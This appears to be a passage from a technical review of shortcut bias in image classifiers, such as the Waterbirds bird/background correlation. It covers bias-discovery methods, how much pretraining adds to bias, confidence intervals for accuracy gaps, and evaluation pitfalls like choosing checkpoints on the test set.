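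Other methods need less access or work on existing models. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a frozen vision model's activations into concepts and uses gradients to find suspicious ones, without group labels. Suppressing these concepts substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a model's output probabilities. It generates images that the model confidently assigns to a class, describes them with a second model, and turns the descriptions into groups. Retraining with those groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds. The results are encouraging, but finding a shortcut that researchers already know about is weaker evidence that a method can find an unknown one.

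A search through many slices will also find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of images, regardless of what they show, and a program checks 200 unrelated slices of 50 images each. About two slices will have an error rate of 22% or more. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the slices a search finds as unconfirmed candidates. In one of its examples, the error rate was 88% for a slice defined by two properties and 95% for one defined by three, but the paper warns that these rates aren't separate evidence about each property.

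Candidate biases need a second test on new data. Ravuru and Srivastava search one part of the training set for patterns that predict a label, correct for the number of patterns tested, and keep only those that replicate on another part. On sentiment classification, their editing test then found that the model relied on none of these patterns, and debiasing against them didn't help. For the bird classifier, researchers should first check that a suspicious slice, such as birds behind branches, reappears in new images. They could then remove the branches from the photographs and see whether the predictions change.

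*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) examines how a fixed model's reliance on shortcuts varies from image to image. This matters because shortcuts could have a small effect on average but a strong one in a few kinds of image.

### Attributing the remaining bias to pretraining

To measure how much pretraining contributes to the bias, researchers can pretrain two encoders on the same birds and backgrounds. The clean pretraining set pairs birds with backgrounds at random, while 95% of the pairs in the biased set follow the correlation between bird type and background. Researchers then fine-tune each encoder on the same biased labelled data, once with debiasing and once without. The table gives invented figures for the gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy, in percentage points.

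| Pretraining | Without debiasing | With debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 6 |
| Biased | 35 | 12 |
| Difference due to pretraining | 15 | 6 |

Biased pretraining adds 15 points to the gap before debiasing and 6 points after it. The debiased model has a gap of 12 points with biased pretraining and 6 points with clean pretraining, so attributing all 12 points to biased pretraining would double its apparent effect.

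Debiasing removes 9 of the 15 points that biased pretraining added to the gap. But the ratio of the gap with biased pretraining to the gap with clean pretraining rises from 1.75 to 2. Debiasing therefore reduces the effect of pretraining in percentage points but not as a ratio, so a study should report the gaps for both kinds of pretraining, before and after debiasing.

The two encoders must also be trained with the same objective, augmentations, training length and hyperparameter search. The debiasing method should take its groups from labels rather than use uLA or DeFund, which would change along with the encoder.

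### How certain the six points are

Suppose that each model is tested on 200 bias-conflicting and 1,800 bias-aligned images. After debiasing, the model with biased pretraining is right on 80% of the bias-conflicting images and the one with clean pretraining on 86%. Both are right on 92% of the bias-aligned images. If the four samples are independent, the standard error of the six-point difference is

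$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}+\frac{0.86\times0.14}{200}+2\times\frac{0.92\times0.08}{1800}}\approx 0.0385$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±7.5 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to 13.5, so this result alone doesn't show that pretraining left any bias. About 94% of the variance comes from the bias-conflicting images, so adding more bias-aligned ones would hardly help.

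Testing both models on the same images usually gives a more precise answer, because many images are easy or hard for both. Only the images on which the models disagree affect the difference. Suppose the 200 bias-conflicting images divide as follows:

| | Biased pretraining, right | Biased pretraining, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining, right | 156 | 16 |
| Clean pretraining, wrong | 4 | 24 |

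If b images favour one model and c favour the other, the variance of the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}{n^2}.$$

Here the models disagree on 20 images. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 57. Suppose they also disagree on 60 of the bias-aligned images, 30 in each direction. The interval for the six-point difference then shrinks to about ±4.4 points (1.6 to 10.4), which excludes zero.

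This interval still describes only two particular trained models, and another random seed could change either one. Suppose researchers repeat the whole comparison five times and find differences of 2, 9, 5, 10 and 4 points. The average is 6 points, with a 95% interval of about ±4.2. Studies often report only three runs, which would widen the interval to about ±8.4 if the spread were the same.

Each repetition should include a new pretraining run for both encoders. If all five reused the same two encoders, the results would show how much fine-tuning varies, but a chance difference between the encoders would affect every result. More runs can't make up for a small test set, because every run would be tested on the same 200 bias-conflicting images.

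Worst-group accuracy is especially uncertain. The classifier's 72.5% in the group table comes from 80 images, so its interval is about ±9.8 points. Taking the lowest of several uncertain figures also biases the result downwards. If two groups of 100 images both had a true accuracy of 80%, the lower of the two measured accuracies would average about 77.7%.

Published results vary in the same way. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists one method's accuracy on Waterbirds as 90.7 ± 0.7% on average and 73.1 ± 7.1% for the worst group. In the studies covered earlier, ordinary training on this dataset has a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% to 74.9%, so a gain of a few points over a figure copied from another paper is weak evidence of improvement.

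### Errors that make debiasing look better

A method that trains without group labels can still rely on them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all methods ultimately do, and it selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy. This makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't show how a method would perform for someone without group labels. uLA's validation score is one attempt to avoid relying on group labels for model selection. *SAGE* (2026) groups its results by whether methods use group labels in training, in validation or not at all.

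Leaving out the labels may not be enough. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in Waterbirds' validation set, so even ordinary validation accuracy is lower for a model that relies on backgrounds. A developer with only biased data would not have such a set. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* uses worst-class accuracy to choose models when there are no group labels. This requires only class labels but can hide a weak group. In the invented example, worst-class accuracy would be 84.8%, although accuracy on waterbirds on land is only 72.5%.

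In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested debiasing methods under more realistic conditions, using small datasets whose validation images had the same strong correlation as the training images. There were too few minority images to choose models and settings reliably. With five such images, for example, one mistake changes the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Delzer and Bender also tested the methods that need group labels, using both true labels and labels inferred from the model's explanations. The tool that inferred the labels had difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance.

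Reporting the checkpoint with the best test accuracy is a related error. Zhang found that worst-group accuracy could fall sharply during training on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments, when upsampling or upweighting balanced the data. A method can therefore seem to work or fail depending on the checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint by test accuracy also inflates the result, because the highest score is partly due to chance. If 20 equally good models had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best would look about 7.5 points better than it was. Checkpoints from one run are more alike, so the effect would be smaller, but researchers should still choose on validation data and use the test set once.

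When encoders differ in accuracy, comparing their gaps can favour the worse one. Suppose one model is right on 95% of bias-aligned images and 85% of bias-conflicting ones, while another is right on 70% and 65%. The second has half the gap but does worse on both groups. A model that guessed at random would have no gap, so studies should report both accuracies. A spuriousness score can also help if each encoder has its own clean reference classifier.

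If one probe fails to find a shortcut, that doesn't show that debiasing has removed it. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two encoders can have the same probe accuracy even though only one has removed the shortcut. They also tested adversarial training, which changes the features until a probe does badly. On sentence inference, it reduced but didn't eliminate the model's reliance on negation. On their artificial text task, it made the model rely on a shortcut that it hadn't used after ordinary training. If a linear probe can't find the background in the bird classifier's features, researchers should still train a new nonlinear probe and, above all, test the classifier on birds with changed backgrounds.
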